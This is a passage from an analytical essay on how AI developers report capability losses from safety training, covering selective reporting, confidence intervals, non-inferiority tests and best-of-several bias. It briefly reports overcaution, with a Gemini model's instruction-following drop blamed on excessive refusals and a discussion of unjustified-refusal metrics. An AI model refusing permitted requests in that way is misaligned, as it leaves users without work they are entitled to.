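Secrecy is another reason for selective reporting. In the *Google Transparency Report*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, Google declines to describe its training data in more detail "for security reasons". It argues that detailed reports could help attackers plant harmful examples in the data or extract private information. A careful ablation could also show commercial rivals which parts of a training recipe matter. Bowen and colleagues accept that security can justify withholding some results from the public, but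 they want developers to share those results with governments.

Developers also stop reporting tests that have become too easy. If every recent model scores above 95%, dropping the test saves space and loses little information. But readers can't tell whether a developer dropped a test for this reason or because the new model did badly on it, unless the developer reports the score once more and explains the decision.

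Competition also gives developers an incentive to report no loss in capability. The Korea Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) reports that Google presented Argon as a way to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. A company in that position has little to gain from announcing that safety training made its model worse at programming, especially if its rivals don't publish such results.

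But developers do publish some bad results despite competition. In the same announcement, Google included four coding benchmarks, and Argon trailed on two of them. According to Liberal.gr's *Gemini*, a Greek article based on reporting by TechCrunch, Google also disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Flash did 4.1% worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on a test of whether answers to text prompts follow Google's safety rules, and 9.6% worse when the prompts included images. Google blamed false alarms for part of the decline, but also described a natural tension between following users' instructions on sensitive subjects and keeping to its safety rules.

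Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer on each problem, scored 10% lower on following instructions. *AI 128 four hours until probably not the apocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the drop was reported as the result of excessive refusals. This is one of the few published capability losses attributed to caution.

### What equal scores can rule out

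Even a developer that publishes everything can miss a loss. Suppose it tests two versions of a model, one with a safety choice and one without, on 500 tasks, and each version scores 70%. The measured loss is zero. If the two scores are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is

0 ± 1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ ±5.7 points

The safety choice could have cost more than five points, or gained as much, and the result would still be unsurprising.

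The interval is narrower if both versions attempt the same tasks and the developer compares them task by task. Only tasks on which the outcomes differ then contribute to the error. If c is the share of such tasks and d is the difference between the two scores, the standard error is

SE = √((c − d²)/n)

If 10% of the tasks change outcome (c = 0.1), half in each direction (d = 0), the interval is 1.96 × √(0.1/500), or about 2.8 points either way. This is half the width for the same amount of testing, but it still includes losses that many customers would care about.

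With this paired test, a real loss of two points would be statistically significant only about 29% of the time, and with independent scores only about 10% of the time. Otherwise, the developer could truthfully write that it had found no significant loss. The phrase "no significant drop" is therefore weak evidence of no loss unless the developer also gives the confidence interval.

Capability loss is even harder to measure on long agentic tasks because benchmarks contain so few of them. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks. With one attempt at each, the same paired calculation gives an uncertainty of about ±7.6 points.

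### Non-inferiority testing

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a new drug is safer or cheaper than an old one and they want to know whether it works about as well. They use a non-inferiority test. Before the trial, they set a margin, which is the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept. The new drug passes only if the data rule out a loss as large as the margin.

For a safety choice in training, the condition would be

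measured loss + 1.96 × SE < margin

The usual test assumes that there is no loss unless the data contradict this. A small, noisy evaluation rarely does, so a developer can get the result it wants by testing too little. A non-inferiority test assumes that the loss is at least as large as the margin, and the developer has to collect enough data to reject that assumption. In the paired example with 500 tasks, the model would pass with a margin of three points and fail with a margin of two.

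| | Independent scores | Same tasks, 10% change outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval with 500 tasks | ±5.7 points | ±2.8 points |
| Tasks needed for an interval of ±1 point | about 16,000 | about 3,800 |
| Tasks needed for a 90% chance of passing with a one-point margin | about 44,000 | about 10,500 |

The last row is larger because the measured loss will rarely be exactly zero, even if the safety choice does not reduce capability. With 3,800 paired tasks, a model that had lost no ability would score slightly below the baseline about half the time and fail the test. To be fairly sure of passing, a developer would need almost three times as many tasks.

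The developer has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise it can choose one that the model passes. The margin should also depend on the skill being tested. A three-point margin might be acceptable on a trivia test but not on a test of whether an agent deletes the right files.

Small losses can add up to a large one even when every model honestly passes its test. If each of five successive models is allowed to score one point lower than the previous one, the last could score four points lower than the first. Comparing each model with the same baseline would prevent this.

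None of the reports in the comparison table includes a test of this kind. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so GPT-5-Mini's equal scores on it would be compatible with a loss of about seven points if each model answered each question once and the scores were independent. The possible loss would be smaller if OpenAI averaged several attempts.

In the card for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google DeepMind writes that the model "satisfied required launch thresholds" for child safety, which expert teams had developed. Without the thresholds or the scores, readers can't judge how demanding the test was. If a developer reported capability loss this way, readers would learn only that the developer found the loss acceptable.

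### Averages, saturated tests and discarded runs

An average over many benchmarks can hide a serious loss in one skill. If one test falls by 10 points and nine others rise by 1 point each, the mean change is

(−10 + 9 × 1) / 10 = −0.1 points

If each change has a standard error of 1.4 points, as in the paired example, and the errors are independent, the average has a standard error of about 0.45 points, so −0.1 looks like no change. The ten-point fall is seven times the standard error of a single change and almost certainly real.

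Picking out the worst result in a long table can also mislead. If a developer runs 20 independent tests on a model that has lost no capability, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant drop. A single bad score is therefore a reason to repeat the test on new questions, not proof of a loss. Naming the most important skills before testing, and setting a margin for each, guards against both mistakes.

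Some tests are too easy to show much of a loss. Suppose 95 of 100 tasks are so easy that a model solves them all with or without safety-motivated training. On the five hard tasks, the training lowers its success rate from 60% to 48%. Its total score falls only from 98.0% to 97.4%, but customers who need help with hard problems would notice that it solves a fifth fewer of them.

A difficult test can also show a cost near zero if it doesn't measure anything the safety training affects. Training a model to ask permission before it deletes files is unlikely to change its answers in a mathematics contest, but it could easily change how much work the model finishes while its user is asleep. Developers therefore need tests that cover what the safety training could plausibly damage, including long tasks with tools and harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones.

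A developer may also try several versions and publish only the last. The computing power and time spent on the failed attempts are part of the alignment tax, but the published scores don't include them. OpenAI disclosed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but most failed training experiments are much less visible.

Publishing only the best-scoring of several versions also tends to understate the capability loss. Suppose five versions all have the same true loss of two points, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. On average, the highest of five such errors is about 1.6 points above zero, so the published loss will tend to be around 0.4 points instead of two, even though the developer has reported a real measurement. To remove the bias, the developer would have to retest the chosen version on tasks that weren't used to choose it. This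 matters for Anthropic's filtering experiment, where the researchers chose the threshold after comparing several.

### Weak constraints

A safety measure may also have a small capability cost because it barely changes the model's behavior. Suppose one kind of training reduces harmful answers from 40% to 38% and lowers a benchmark score by 0.1 points, while another reduces them from 40% to 2% and lowers the score by 2 points. The first lowers the score by one twentieth as much, but the two are almost equally efficient, losing 0.05 and about 0.053 benchmark points for each percentage point of reduction in harmful answers. A developer that advertised the first kind's small benchmark loss without its small safety benefit would give the impression that making a model safer hardly affects its capability.

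The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* shows why a change in refusals should be read alongside the change in safety. Compared with an earlier model, the text safety score changed by −0.33% and the measure of unjustified refusals by −0.08%. Because safety barely changed, these figures don't show how a large improvement in safety would affect unjustified refusals, though Google could reasonably describe the two models as equivalent in these respects. The differences may also be noise. If they are percentage points and the underlying refusal rate is about 10%, it would take more than a million independent prompts per model to distinguish 0.08 from zero.

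A baseline that is already constrained leads to the same mistake. Bowen and colleagues point out that Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests of Llama models as "without guardrails", even though the models still often refused. If a developer used such a model as its unconstrained baseline, it would underestimate both the benefit and the cost of safety training.

A reported capability loss near zero is informative only alongside a large, well-measured gain in safety. In Xie and colleagues' best result, safe answers rose by 60 points with no loss in reasoning. That is much better evidence that training can make a model safer with little loss of capability than unchanged benchmark scores reported without safety results. However, the result comes from one small model, and the training may still have increased false refusals.

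### When a small cost is probably real

Developers can fairly reply that the capability loss may be small because they have become good at limiting it. Most questions on a science or programming test have nothing to do with dangerous requests, so there is no obvious reason that learning to refuse those requests should make a model worse at the test. Competition also gives developers a strong reason to reduce the loss by changing how they train, and not merely to hide it, since customers and outside testers can notice a weaker product.

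Developers can also object to the standard of proof. They change many parts of training for commercial reasons, such as to make answers shorter or friendlier, and nobody asks them to prove that each change lowers scores by less than one point on every skill. Applying that standard only to safety training would make it look unusually harmful to capability. This is a good argument against assuming a hidden loss, but it doesn't justify claiming that there is none. A developer with 500 paired tasks could avoid the dispute by writing that it had ruled out a loss of more than three points on those tasks.

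Stronger evidence would come from splitting a model into two copies late in training, then training one on safety tasks and the other for the same amount on ordinary tasks. Before testing, the developer would publish the largest loss it would accept in each of the most important skills. It would then test both copies on the same several thousand tasks and report the capability loss with its uncertainty interval. The copies would also have to differ greatly on safety tests. If the loss stayed below the published limits when the developer repeated the training with different random seeds and at several model sizes, it would be reasonable to expect a small loss in the released model too.

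The test would work better if someone other than the developer chose the tasks, because the developer could not then pick those its model did well on. Readers would also need the result for each task. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi argues that outsiders should be able to follow a system card from a measured behavior to the claim based on it, and then to the remaining risk. A list of passes and failures would let them do this for a claim about capability. They could recalculate the interval, see which kinds of task the model got worse at, and check whether a good average hid a bad result.

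The usual reasons for leaving results out are weaker for an experiment that splits a model into two versions late in training. This costs far less than training a second model from scratch, and a list of passes and failures reveals almost nothing about the training data. The experiment would still not measure any loss from choices made before the split, such as filtering the pretraining data.
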